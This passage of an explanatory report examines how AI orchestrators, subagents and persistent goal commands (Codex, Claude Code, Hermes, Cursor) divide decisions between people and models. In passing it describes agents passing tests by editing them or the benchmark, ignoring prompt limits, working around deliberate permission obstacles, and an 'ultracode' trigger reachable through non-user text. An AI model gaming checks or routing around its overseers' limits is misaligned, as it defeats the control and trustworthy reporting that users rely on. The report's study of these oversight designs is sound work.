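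In the more cautious settings, the user sees the planned phases and can read the script before approving it. Once the run starts, the user can pause or stop it but can't give it new instructions. To prevent runaway loops, the software limits a run to 1,000 agents in total, whatever script the model writes. By default, Claude is also told to use fewer than ten agents, or fewer than five on one of the cheaper plans, but Anthropic calls this advice, and a request that needs more agents can override it.

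Users can give up much of this control by turning on a setting called "ultracode". Claude then decides which tasks call for a workflow and may run several in a row for one request. The warning about unusually large runs no longer appears, and in the permission mode called "auto", Claude Code doesn't ask for approval before the first launch. Typing "ultracode" in a single request starts one workflow. The word used to work even when it reached Claude in a comment on proposed code or an automatic message from another service, so someone other than the user could have started a large run. Anthropic has since limited it to prompts that a person types.

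### Orchestrators trained by reward

The lead agents described so far rely on general-purpose models and written instructions. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to orchestrate. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The reward shapes the model's later decisions, so it matters whether the reward covers only the task at hand or a longer period.

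The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this method to train Kimi K2.5, a model it released in January 2026. The May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other industrial system in its collection whose developer had disclosed training the orchestrator this way. Other companies may do so privately, using rewards that outsiders can't examine.

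Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* gives the reward as a sum of three terms:

reward = λ₁ × (subagents created) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. This encourages it to try working in parallel, because during training it tends to fall back on a single agent. But it can then collect reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero over training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

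Moonshot also measures the length of a run in "critical steps", adding up the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest subagent at each stage. Suppose the orchestrator spends 2 steps dividing a question among three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then 3 steps merging their answers. The agents take 57 steps altogether, but the run has only 2 + 30 + 3 = 35 critical steps. The count falls to 20 if the orchestrator splits the longest job into two jobs of 15 steps, but stays at 35 if it splits the shortest job instead.

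The orchestrator learns how to divide a question, how many subagents to create, what roles to give them and which of them can work at the same time. Moonshot AI keeps the subagents frozen during this training, which its *Agent Swarm Capabilities* says makes it clear that the orchestrator's decisions are responsible for a good or bad result. The company says K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. For K2.6, released in April 2026, the figures are 300 subagents and more than 4,000 calls.

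All the terms in the published reward formula concern the task the orchestrator received. The orchestrator gets no reward for continuing to run or for keeping computing power, but it also gets no penalty for using computing power. Once the weights have shrunk to zero, fifty unnecessary subagents don't change the reward unless they worsen the result, and they don't add critical steps unless one of them is the slowest. Bostrom's condition for unlimited checking, that checking has no relevant downside for the agent, therefore partly holds during training. In the product, limits and prices provide the downside. In Moonshot's BrowseComp test, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps and each subagent at most 100, and customers pay several times as many credits for a swarm as for an ordinary agent.

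*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic system that does include the cost in the orchestrator's training reward. The orchestrator works through milestones, which are concrete intermediate objectives it can check. For each milestone, it draws up subtasks, notes which depend on others, and assigns them to agents. When the results come back, it either sets another milestone or answers the question.

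Liu and colleagues test whether a decision was good by returning to that point in the run, letting the orchestrator choose again, and comparing what follows. They reward each decision on three criteria.

- The performance reward depends on how many of the runs that follow from a decision end in a correct answer, and allows for small samples. It is the probability that the decision's true success rate beats that of a decision with no successes in the same number of tries. One success in one try scores about 0.83, and four in four about 0.996.
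- The cost reward is positive if the work that follows costs less than the average for the alternatives at the same point, and negative if it costs more.
- The completeness reward is 1 if the plan is well formed and runs successfully, and 0 otherwise.

Across seven tests, the trained orchestrator beat the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points and got 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance for its cost. This training discourages taking unnecessary resources. As in Moonshot's case, the objective ends once the question is answered, since a run counts as a success only if its answer matches the reference.

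A model can learn habits that carry over between queries even when each reward covers only one query. If Moonshot had kept rewarding the creation of subagents to the end of training, the orchestrator could have learned to create too many on every task. This general habit of using more resources than necessary would fall well short of an open-ended goal, but it would come from a badly chosen reward for a bounded goal. The helper terms in a reward are therefore worth examining as closely as the main term.

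### How well models orchestrate

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The tasks include difficult mathematics, downloading the right versions of files, diagnosing software failures and writing long surveys. To isolate orchestration skill, Gao and colleagues barred the lead model from using tools or answering by itself, and hid part of the task's context from it. The lead model could only create subagents, choose a model for each from a shared pool, and combine their work.

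OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 50.5, and the top score on six of the eight tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed with an average of 43.5. Even GPT-5.4 scored only about 10 on diagnosing software failures and on a treasure hunt that required two kinds of subagent to explore a map. The averages combine different scoring methods, so they are more a rough ranking than a measure of ability. Newer models may do better.

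A separate assessment of the process found that models were weakest overall at merging partial answers into a single sound one, and better at dividing up and assigning work. A lead agent that merges findings badly also has a poor basis for judging whether it has enough to stop. A language model did the scoring, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias.

On mathematics and file downloads, results generally improved with cost, but on most of the other tasks some cheap runs did almost as well as the best ones. Running more subagents at once didn't reliably save time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents in parallel, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi also came ninth out of ten on average and scored only 12 on wide web searches, the kind of work Moonshot uses to advertise its swarm. These results suggest that a model can learn to work in parallel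 without learning when that is useful. However, Gao and colleagues ran Kimi in their own framework with unfamiliar subagents, so this is hardly a fair test of Moonshot's product.

Lead agents also have limited information about their subagents. Gao and colleagues added notes from earlier runs to the lead model's context, which raised GPT-5.4's score on software failures from 10 to 16.4. Removing the notes on what each subagent model does well hurt performance more than removing either of the other two kinds. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so gains on unfamiliar work may be smaller.

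### What the lead agent decides

The six decisions divide in much the same way across the three systems that their makers describe in most detail.

| Decision | Claude's Research feature | Magentic-One | Dynamic workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the objective | User | User | User |
| Split it into subtasks | Lead agent | Orchestrator | Model, when it writes the script |
| Start the next step | Lead agent, then code for the citations | Orchestrator | Script |
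| Judge it met | Lead agent | Orchestrator | A test in the script, or an agent the script calls |
| Change or end it | Lead agent ends the search | Orchestrator, or a limit on attempts or time | Script ends the run, and the user can stop it early |
| Set budget and permissions | Anthropic's engineers, with some choice left to the lead agent | Developer | User and Anthropic |

In every case, a model decides how to split the work. In the two systems that work turn by turn, the model also starts nearly every step and judges whether the work is done. How many subagents it creates affects the bill, but within limits that people set.

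A lead agent also gains some influence over the objective, because it judges when the work is done. Someone who asks for the AI agent companies of 2025 hasn't said whether a bank that builds agents for its own staff counts, or whether 50 names are enough. The lead agent settles both when it divides up the question and decides to stop. The bicycle shop's manager leaves a similar gap when she asks for a "faster" checkout without giving a number. An effort rule limits how much work the agents do, but it doesn't define a good answer. A user who cares how these gaps are filled has to say so in the request, or use a system like *Magentic-UI* that shows the plan first.

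A lead agent also gives its subagents objectives, though these come from the user's request and carry less authority. In "auto" mode, Claude Code has a separate model review the subagents' actions. Anthropic says an instruction from a workflow script doesn't count as a user request in this review. For example, if a script contains an instruction for a subagent to delete a folder, the reviewing model doesn't treat it as evidence that the user wanted the folder deleted.

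The lead agent does not choose the next question in any of these systems. Magentic-One's task ledger lasts only as long as the task. Moonshot AI tells users to switch to a single agent for follow-up requests after a swarm delivers its results. Claude Code has a command that repeats a workflow at regular intervals, but the user decides whether to use it.

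## What a subagent is told and allowed to do

A lead agent has to describe each subtask in words because a subagent usually starts with no record of the conversation so far. Developers choose the subagent's tools, decide whether it can start subagents of its own, and limit how long it can run. It normally stops when it returns a result. As in the business workflows, software enforces some of these limits, while others are only written instructions.

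### The brief

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that gives subagents little information beyond a brief. The lead agent sends the brief, and the subagent runs its own searches without access to the lead agent's history. It then returns a report, which the lead agent receives without the intermediate steps. The same model plays both roles, so a subagent is as capable as the lead agent, though it has less information and one fewer tool.

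In one example, the question asks for an Australian motorway that fits seven clues. The lead agent started three subagents at once to research the road, a railway the same builders had worked on, and the project's former name. All three identified the Coomera Connector in Queensland. Only the lead agent had all three reports and could compare them. It then noticed an inconsistency in the clue about the builders and started two more subagents to check the contractors and the state premier's funding promise.

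The system's instructions tell the lead agent to treat each subagent as a new colleague. Besides the subtask, the brief should explain why the work matters, what the lead agent has established, what is still uncertain and which lines of inquiry have failed. Lan and colleagues say that subagents given an instruction without this context tend to search aimlessly or recheck facts the lead agent has already confirmed. In Anthropic's research system, briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage" similarly led subagents to duplicate each other's work. A fuller brief would state the objective, the format of the answer, the sources to use and the boundaries of the task. For example, one subagent might research the effect on carmakers in 2021, and another the factories due to open next year.

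Lan and colleagues tested the effect of their instructions by running DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 BrowseComp questions. It scored 47.7 without delegation, 50.0 with a delegation tool and only a description of its inputs, and 57.7 with the full instructions. The first gain amounts to about five questions and could be chance. The second is more convincing, but the full instructions also encouraged the model to delegate more often and required subagents to cite their sources. The test therefore supports the instructions as a whole, but can't show how much of the gain came from better briefs.

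Lan and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on records of successful runs. Before training, this model never used the delegation tool, even with the full instructions. Training raised its BrowseComp score from 43.4 to 68.1. With delegation switched off, the trained model scored 52.0 on the 200 questions, against 43.5 before training, so part of the improvement came from better general research skills.

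### Limits in software and limits in words

Each kind of limit has a part that software can enforce and a part that depends on a model's cooperation.

| Limit | What software can enforce | What depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Which text reaches the subagent | Writing a clear brief and sticking to it |
| Context | A fresh window without the lead agent's history | Including everything the subagent needs |
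| Tools | A list of permitted or forbidden tools | Using a permitted tool only as intended |
| Further subagents | No delegation tool, or a maximum depth | Delegating only when it helps |
| End of work | A cap on steps, time or text | Stopping once the answer is good enough |

A Claude Code user can define a subagent in a short file with instructions and a list of tools, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The subagent can use only the tools on that list, so the documentation reviewer in Anthropic's example can read and search files but not change them.

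Claude Code also takes some tools away from ordinary subagents, even if the user's file lists them. These include the tools for asking the user a question, scheduling a later wake-up and launching a workflow. A subagent can start other subagents until it reaches a depth limit, where it loses the delegation tool. SearchSwarm never gives subagents that tool, so delegation stops after one level.

Tool lists restrict subagents less than they appear to. If the user leaves the list out, the subagent inherits every tool available to subagents. Claude Code also ignores a misspelled setting without reporting an error, so a typo in the name of the "forbidden tools" setting leaves those tools available. One of Anthropic's examples, a "safe researcher", lacks the file-editing tools but keeps a command line, which can also change files unless a separate permission rule blocks the command.

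The test system that Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) built for *MS-Eval*, a benchmark of delegation in office work, limits subagents through both their tools and their prompts. Subagents have no tool for declaring the whole task finished, and they are also told never to try. Other limits depend more on the prompt. The subagent that handles email and calendars is told to act only on the recipients and dates in its brief, but permission to send email doesn't by itself restrict the address. The web researcher is told to stay "read-only in spirit", but its tools let it click on web pages, and a click can submit a form.

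Models do ignore such instructions. The lead agent's prompt in MS-Eval requires it to call a completion tool at the end of every task, but Ding and colleagues note that many models fail to do so. This does little harm because a run also ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, but ignoring a rule about who may receive an email could do more harm.

During long jobs, automatic summaries of the conversation can drop a prohibition, which is another reason to enforce limits in software. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal agents that requires explicit authorisation before high-risk operations. Summarising the conversation can't remove a check that runs outside it.

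### How the work ends

A subagent usually decides for itself that its part is done, and the lead agent doesn't have to approve the moment of stopping.

Subagents can also be stopped by fixed limits. In SearchSwarm, a subagent whose context grows beyond 64,000 tokens must give its final answer immediately, and it can take at most 50 turns (here, single rounds of reasoning and tool use). On BrowseComp, a pronounced cluster of subagents reached the 50-turn limit, so this limit often ended hard searches. MS-Eval allows each agent 100 steps and two hours, and ends a run after six repetitive tool calls in a row.

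A subagent can sometimes continue working after it sends a report. If a Claude Code subagent reaches its turn limit, the software marks its output as partial, and the lead agent can resume the subagent. Users can also give a subagent memory that lasts across sessions. Members of an agent team have tools for creating scheduled jobs, which ordinary background subagents lack, so a team member may be able to set up an ongoing task.

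### What gets lost on the way back

The lead agent has to judge work it hasn't seen, so Lan and colleagues require subagents to cite a source for every important conclusion. On GAIA, 26.4 per cent of the trained lead agent's tool calls opened web pages, and 11.1 per cent were searches. They attribute this to the lead agent following citations to check them. But citations can't help the lead agent check facts that the subagent left out of its report.

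Findings can also fail to reach another subagent that needs them. In Anthropic's code review example, the security subagent might find a login flaw that changes the assessment of the program's architecture. The orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. After several such handoffs, important details often disappear.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, offered an earlier taxonomy of failures. MS-Eval adds a direct comparison with a single agent on the same tasks. Ding and colleagues tested eight models on 166 tasks, such as collecting data from several systems and turning it into a spreadsheet and a presentation. In 124 cases, a model failed when it had subagents available but succeeded as a single agent. More than half of these failures came from faulty or unverified work passed from one agent to the next.

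In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to report on the workload of teaching assistants. A data subagent took only a few steps and returned a summary that left out information. Other subagents relied on the summary to prepare a spreadsheet, notes and emails. The run failed after 41 critical steps, although a single agent had solved the task in 21.

The instructions may have made such failures more likely. In this version of the test, the lead agent's prompt includes the instruction "Trust sub-agent outputs that satisfy their return contract". The contract specifies the form of the output, so a summary can satisfy it and still omit something important. SearchSwarm's prompt, by contrast, includes a warning that subagents can misread sources and hide gaps. Running MS-Eval again with that warning would show how many of the failures come from delegation itself.

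The effect of having subagents varied widely between models. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max each solved 10.2 percentage points more of the tasks with subagents than alone, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 21.7 points fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol also delegated in 93.5 per cent of the tasks that, according to the benchmark's annotations, a single agent could handle efficiently. Ding and colleagues counted 625 cases in which the delegation set-up did better in some respect. In 305 of them, the lead agent never delegated, so subagents cannot explain the improvement. They suggest that the different prompt sometimes led to a better solution, but some of these differences may be chance variation between runs.

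The descriptions of the available subagents can change how often a lead agent delegates. With a few general subagents, a DeepSeek model failed to delegate in 52.8 per cent of the tasks marked as needing it. With specialists for areas such as academic papers and market data, the figure fell to 16.8 per cent, but unnecessary delegation rose from 9.0 to 57.1 per cent.

Ding and colleagues also gave the same model a near-perfect delegation plan, written in advance for each task. The plans require very full briefs. In a literature survey, each subagent must receive the exact title and identifier of its paper, never just "paper row 3". The published scores, converted into ratios, give the model about the same success rate as a single agent on the tasks it delegated. It saved time, needing about 13 per cent fewer critical steps on the tasks it solved, but cost more than three times as much.

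### Is a subagent safer if it knows less?

The argument about endless goals gives some reason to think so. The subagent that measures one query for the bicycle shop doesn't need to know that the owner wants more profit, and it doesn't need an advertising budget. If it also starts each assignment without a memory, it can't easily continue a plan from one to the next.

But developers have a reason to tell subagents more, since Lan and colleagues found that subagents waste work when they know too little. Telling them more doesn't have to turn a bounded task into an open-ended one. The instruction "Measure this query, because slow pages lose sales" mentions the larger aim, but the task still ends with a measurement, and the subagent isn't asked to increase sales by every available means.

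A narrow brief can also make a subagent more dangerous, because the subagent may not recognise when its task conflicts with what the user wants. Suppose the shop's manager mentions that the accountant needs last year's orders, and the lead agent later tells a subagent to delete old records to speed up the database. If the brief leaves out the accountant, the subagent can't know to keep those orders. In Claude Code, it also can't ask the manager, so it can only go ahead or return the problem to the lead agent. Splitting a job can similarly hide a harmful purpose, so a model that would refuse the whole job may carry out one piece of it.

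SearchSwarm and MS-Eval measure correct answers, steps and costs, so they don't settle which effect is stronger. The answer probably depends on the subagent's tools. If it can only read, missing context will mostly produce a poor report, which someone can check before acting on it. If it can delete records or send payments, it may do damage before anyone reads its report, so it needs to know about the accountant, though not the owner's profit target. Claude Code's defaults fit this distinction between read-only and other subagents fairly well. Its two built-in read-only research subagents start without the project's file of standing instructions, while most others receive it.

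## Goals that persist across turns and who decides they are met

When an agent's turn ends, a person normally decides whether to send it back to work. On a long job, that person may type little more than "keep going" for hours. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers added commands that send the agent back automatically. The user states a condition once, and software starts another turn each time the agent stops before it is met. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes the change as a move from "do this next thing" to "keep working until this outcome is true".

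An objective that lasts beyond a single turn is closer to the persistent goals in Omohundro's argument. How much closer depends on who writes the completion condition, who judges whether it has been met, and who can stop the work.

### The Ralph loop

Some programmers had already built such loops for themselves. In July 2025, Geoffrey Huntley shared a one-line command that gives a coding agent a file of instructions, waits for it to finish, and gives it the same file again. Programmers call this the Ralph loop, after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. Each run leaves its work in the project's files, where the next run can read it, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier runs.

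Huntley's command, which DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* reproduces, has no stopping condition, so it would keep restarting the agent after the work was complete. The usual remedy is to check the output with something like a test suite and stop the loop when the tests pass. In HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*, an early user advises against using the loop for exploratory work or without a known end state and a way to test for it.

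Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a Claude Code plugin with nearly 200,000 installs, intercepts the agent's attempt to end a session and resubmits the original prompt. OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained a goal command at the end of April 2026. The programmer Simon Willison described it as OpenAI's version of the same loop in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026).

### How Codex keeps a goal going

A Codex user sets a goal by typing "/goal" followed by the outcome they want. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, this text is both the starting prompt and the test for completion, and the user can adjust the constraints later with ordinary messages. Codex stores the goal with the thread, which is one conversation plus its record of files, commands and results, and doesn't pass it to other threads.

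When a turn ends, the software starts another only under these conditions:

- The goal is active and within its budget.
- The thread is idle, with no other work pending.
- No message from the user is waiting.

If an automatic turn passes without a tool call, the software doesn't start the next one. This prevents a model from running indefinitely while only writing text about the task.

In Codex, the model can start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the software can pause, resume or clear it, or stop it for reaching its budget. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026), an outside reading of the code, reports that the model's instructions tell it to create a goal only on explicit request and not to infer one from an ordinary task. The tool for creating goals also fails if the thread already has one, so the model can't use it to replace an active objective. In a later version,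 the model can also mark a goal "blocked", according to 60ke's outside reading, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*.

Each automatic turn begins with a hidden message containing the objective, the number of tokens used so far and instructions for checking completion. The version that 60ke quotes tells the model to keep the full objective and not to "redefine success around a smaller or easier task". The model must treat completion as unproven until it has compared each requirement with the actual state of the project. It may report a goal as blocked only after meeting the same obstacle in three consecutive turns.

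OpenAI evidently wrote these instructions for agents that stop too early or give up too easily. But an obstacle can also be a limit that someone set on purpose, such as a missing permission. An agent that must meet such an obstacle three times before declaring itself blocked has two extra turns to look for a way around it.

People don't always write the goals themselves. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that engineers at Trail of Bits, a security company, rarely type the /goal command. They give Codex files that describe the likely threats, tell it to write the goal, and let it set the goal through a tool call. One engineer asked for a goal to find a single critical flaw in kubernetes-client that a remote attacker could exploit.

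The engineer chose the program and the kind of flaw, but the model wrote the exact completion condition it would later use to judge its own work. OpenAI recommends that users read and tighten such a draft before they activate it, but this step is easy to skip when the model sets the goal directly. The kubernetes-client goal may also be impossible to meet, since the program might contain no such flaw. Anthropic's research agents had a similar problem when they kept looking for sources that did not exist.

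### From 180 to 135 milliseconds

OpenAI's main example of a good goal is close to the request that the bicycle shop's manager made. Codex has to reduce the "p95 latency" of a checkout to below 120 milliseconds on a set benchmark while the correctness tests still pass. The p95 latency is the response time that 95 of every 100 requests stay within. The condition has two parts, and both have to hold:

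finished = (p95 latency < 120 ms) and (all correctness tests pass)

Suppose the checkout starts at 180 ms and Codex gets it down to 135. After an ordinary prompt, Codex would probably report this 25 per cent improvement and wait. Under the goal, it has to continue until the checkout takes less than 120 ms and the correctness tests pass. Without the tests, Codex could gain speed by leaving out something the shop needs, such as the check that an item is in stock. If the benchmark won't run at all, Codex has to report the problem and can't claim success.

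OpenAI contrasts this goal with "Improve performance", which it calls weak because it has no finish line. Like the manager's "faster", the phrase can be read as an open-ended objective or as a trivial one that any gain satisfies, in which case Codex could stop at 179 ms. The model has to choose between these readings unless the user specifies a figure such as 120 ms.

A numerical target can still end the work too early if the measurement is noisy. Suppose the target is a p95 latency below 120 ms and the true figure is 125 ms, but one benchmark run in ten comes out below 120. If Codex makes ten useless changes and runs the benchmark after each, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Requiring three passing runs in a row cuts the chance of a false pass to one in a thousand for each set of three. OpenAI advises users to say in the goal how Codex should handle an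 unreliable benchmark. Bostrom's paperclip maker fails in the opposite way, by checking too much.

Research tasks are harder to bound in this way. In another of OpenAI's examples, Codex has to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a paper on whether neural networks can learn to hedge financial risks. Codex can't repeat the work exactly because the paper doesn't include the random seeds, training data or saved models. The recommended goal is to produce the "strongest evidence-backed reproduction", which has no end point if taken literally, because evidence can nearly always be stronger. But the goal also requires Codex to attempt every headline result, then finish with a report that separates what it reproduced, what it approximated and what it couldn't repeat. The paper has a finite number of headline results, so Codex can finish the job even if it can't reproduce some of them.

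### Claude Code's separate evaluator

Claude Code gained its own goal command in May 2026. The main difference from Codex is that the model doing the work doesn't decide when the goal is complete. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default one from Anthropic's Haiku line. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

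- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and Claude takes the reason as guidance.
- "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" clears the goal and records it as failed.

claudekit, an independent guide, describes an earlier version that returned only yes or no. A search for a flaw that didn't exist could then have received "no" after every turn. The third verdict gives the evaluator a way to end such a search.

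Each company's arrangement has a weakness that the other avoids. When Codex audits its own work, it can open files and rerun the tests, but models tend to favour their own findings, as Anthropic has observed of Claude. Claude Code's evaluator didn't do the work it judges, but it has no tools and can't look at anything outside the conversation. If Claude runs half the tests and writes that all of them passed, the evaluator can detect the error only from the printed output.

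Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that Claude's output can show are met, such as a test command finishing without errors. It also suggests listing what must not change, for example "no other test file is modified". This matters because an agent can make a failing test pass by editing the test.

A user can limit the length of a run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal. Claude reports its progress against the clause, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. The software has no counter to enforce this limit, but it does enforce others. If Claude answers the evaluator for several turns without using a tool, the loop stops and the user regains control, but the goal stays set. If the credit balance runs out or the model becomes unavailable, the software clears the goal.

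Setting a goal gives Claude no new permissions. In manual mode, it still asks before any tool call that the user's settings don't already allow. In auto mode, the software approves tool calls, so a user who also sets a goal no longer approves individual actions or the start of each turn.

While a subagent is running in the background, the software postpones the evaluation, and after 30 minutes it prompts Claude to check on the unfinished work. It prompts Claude again after another hour and then every two hours. If the session is idle, the software can start a turn to do this. It used to do so without limit, but newer versions allow three such turns before the user has to send a message. When a turn fails for a temporary reason, such as an overloaded server, Claude Code now retries up to three times and then pauses the goal.

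### Scripts as judges

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a goal command modelled on Codex's, but its judge gets even less information than Claude Code's. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, the judge reads the goal, about the last four kilobytes of the agent's latest reply (perhaps 700 words), and a list of background processes that the agent has started. If the judge fails, for instance because of a network fault, the agent continues working by default.

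Hermes compensates with a firmer limit, which by default pauses the goal after 20 automatic turns until a person resumes it. Nous Research calls this turn budget "the real backstop" because, by its own account, the judge makes mistakes. A premature "done" verdict leaves the user with unfinished work, while a mistaken "continue" keeps the agent using tokens on a finished job. The second error is nearer to the behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom worry about. It is also likelier, because the company deliberately made the judge cautious about declaring success, but the turn limit stops it.

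Users of Hermes can also add a "quality gate", a command (such as a test suite) that must succeed before the judge evaluates the work. If the command fails, the agent receives the error output and tries again. If it still fails after the permitted number of retries, three by default, Hermes pauses the goal.

Claude Code has a similar feature called Stop hooks, which are scripts or prompts that run each time Claude finishes a turn and can make it keep working. The goal command is a Stop hook that uses a model to check whether the goal is met. A goal lasts for one session, while a Stop hook in a settings file applies to every session that the file covers.

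For the checkout, a script could run the benchmark and the tests directly, so nobody would have to rely on Claude's description of the results. But the script's reliability depends on the files it uses, and an agent with permission to change the benchmark could lower the measured time without making the checkout faster.

### Work that starts on a timer

A goal starts another turn when the last one left work unfinished. The other way to keep an agent working is to start it on a schedule, whether or not any work remains. Claude Code's "/loop" command repeats a prompt while a session is open. With a fixed interval, such as every five minutes, it repeats the prompt until the user cancels it or seven days pass. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, the seven-day expiry limits how long a forgotten loop can run.

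If the user gives no interval, Claude rather than a clock decides when the next run starts. After each run, it chooses a delay of between one minute and one hour, depending on what it found, or ends the loop if the task is complete. If it does neither, the software runs it once more about 20 minutes later and ends the loop if it again does neither.

Typing "/loop" alone runs instructions that Anthropic wrote. Claude continues any unfinished work from the conversation, deals with comments and failed tests on the current code change, and, if nothing else is pending, looks for bugs or simplifies the code. The last task has no end point, because almost any program could be a little simpler. It is perhaps the closest thing in these products to an open-ended objective set by the vendor rather than the user. Its scope is still narrow, because the instructions rule out new initiatives and allow irreversible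 actions, such as deleting files, only to continue something the user has already authorised. This loop also expires after seven days.

Scheduled tasks in the cloud have no such expiry. They run on Anthropic's servers even when the user's computer is off, at most once an hour, and without asking for permission. Anthropic suggests using them for a morning review of proposed code changes or a weekly check of the outside software a project relies on. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), each task exits when its goal is met, but "the routine itself runs until you turn it off".

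In one of that guide's examples, an agent checks a feedback channel for bug reports every hour and may not stop until it has dealt with every report "found this run". The wording matters because it fixes the set of reports at the start. If the condition were instead an empty queue, as in one of Anthropic's suggestions for the goal command, and customers reported bugs faster than the agent fixed them, a run might never finish.

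According to the same guide, what a user hands over depends on the kind of loop: the stop condition with a goal, the trigger with a timer, and the prompt with a routine that responds to incoming events. Handing over the prompt affects the six decisions most, because no person types the next request. In the feedback example, any customer who reports a bug gives the agent its next task, though the developer has decided in advance what kind of task it can be.

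### The six decisions

The developer of the shop's checkout could use any of these commands, and each divides the decisions somewhat differently.

| Decision | Codex Goals | Claude Code goals | Hermes goals | Claude Code schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the objective | User, sometimes in the model's words | User | User, sometimes with a model's draft | User, or Anthropic's built-in prompt |
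| Split it into subtasks | Working model | Working model | Working model | Working model |
| Start the next step | Software, when the thread is idle | Software, after "not yet met" | Software, after "continue" or a failed gate | A clock or an event, or Claude in a self-paced loop |
| Judge it met | Working model | Separate small model | Judge model, after any gates pass | Working model, unless the user adds a goal or hook |
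| Change or end it | User; the model can mark it complete or blocked | User; the evaluator can end it | User; the judge can end or pause it | User; Claude can end a self-paced loop |
| Set budget and permissions | User and OpenAI | User and Anthropic | User, with 20 turns as the default | User and Anthropic |

The "next step" in the table is the next turn or scheduled run, not the next tool call.

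None of these commands has the working model choose its next objective, apart from the small choices in the built-in maintenance prompt. Who decides whether an objective has been met is less settled and can depend on a single setting.

### How firm the limits are

OpenAI and Anthropic advise users to state when a goal is met, but both commands accept any text of up to 4,000 characters, so a user can type "make the checkout better" instead of a target in milliseconds. OpenAI's advice isn't entirely consistent. *Follow a goal* says a good goal is "bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog", but it also recommends the command for games and prototypes that Codex can "keep improving".

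Given a vague goal, Codex might take its instructions literally and conclude that it can't prove the checkout is good enough. A token budget would eventually stop it, but patleeman notes that the budget is optional. Without one, the work can continue until the model marks the goal complete or blocked, produces a turn without tool calls, or uses up the account's allowance, or until the user steps in. Claude Code's evaluator would have to judge the same vague goal with less information. Hermes has the firmest default against this mistake because it would pause after 20 turns regardless of the judge's verdict.

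Even a precise goal can be judged met on poor evidence. Suppose Claude measures the checkout after the server has already stored the page's data in memory, which makes requests unusually fast, and reports a p95 latency of 110 ms. The number is accurate, but if Claude doesn't mention the stored data, the evaluator can't tell that ordinary customers still wait 140 ms. Claude may not have noticed either. The problem is worse for visual work, where a text transcript may contain little information about how the page looks. For such work, claudekit recommends a strict limit on turns because the loop may otherwise drift indefinitely.

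Even the limits that software enforces can reset when a goal resumes. Resuming a paused goal in Hermes resets its turn count. Claude Code restores an unfinished goal when the user reopens the session, and it resets the turn count, the timer and the record of tokens used. In the April 2026 version of Codex that patleeman describes, reopening a thread reactivates a paused goal, so a user who wants the work to stop for good has to clear the goal.

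## Long software and research projects: which decisions people keep

A goal command usually keeps one agent working toward one condition. In 2026, several teams ran dozens or hundreds of agents on a single project for days or months and described how they did it. Nobody could approve every step at that scale. People could still choose the project, set its milestones, split the work and accept or reject the result, but they didn't always make all of these decisions themselves.

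### Cursor's planners and workers

The coding company Cursor wanted to know how far agents could take projects that usually take a human team months. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that the company's first design had no hierarchy. Each agent claimed a task from a shared file and locked it so that no other agent would take it. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Replacing the locks helped, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the work went on for long periods without progress.

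Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explore the code, create tasks, and can start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completes its assigned task and ignores the rest of the project. At the end of a cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh.

Cursor told this system to build a web browser from scratch, and in close to a week the agents wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the browser "kind of works" and that nobody had intervened during the run (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

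People chose to build a browser, and planner agents made nearly all the decisions that followed. The request gives little indication of when to stop, because a browser can always support one more feature of the web. In Willison's summary, the judge decided whether the project was complete. Lin doesn't say whether the judge or a person ended the browser run, but acknowledges that agents "occasionally run for far too long". Cursor found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier and take more shortcuts than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

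Human review mattered more when the code was meant for Cursor's own product. Agents spent over three weeks moving its code from the interface framework Solid to React. The result passed the automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

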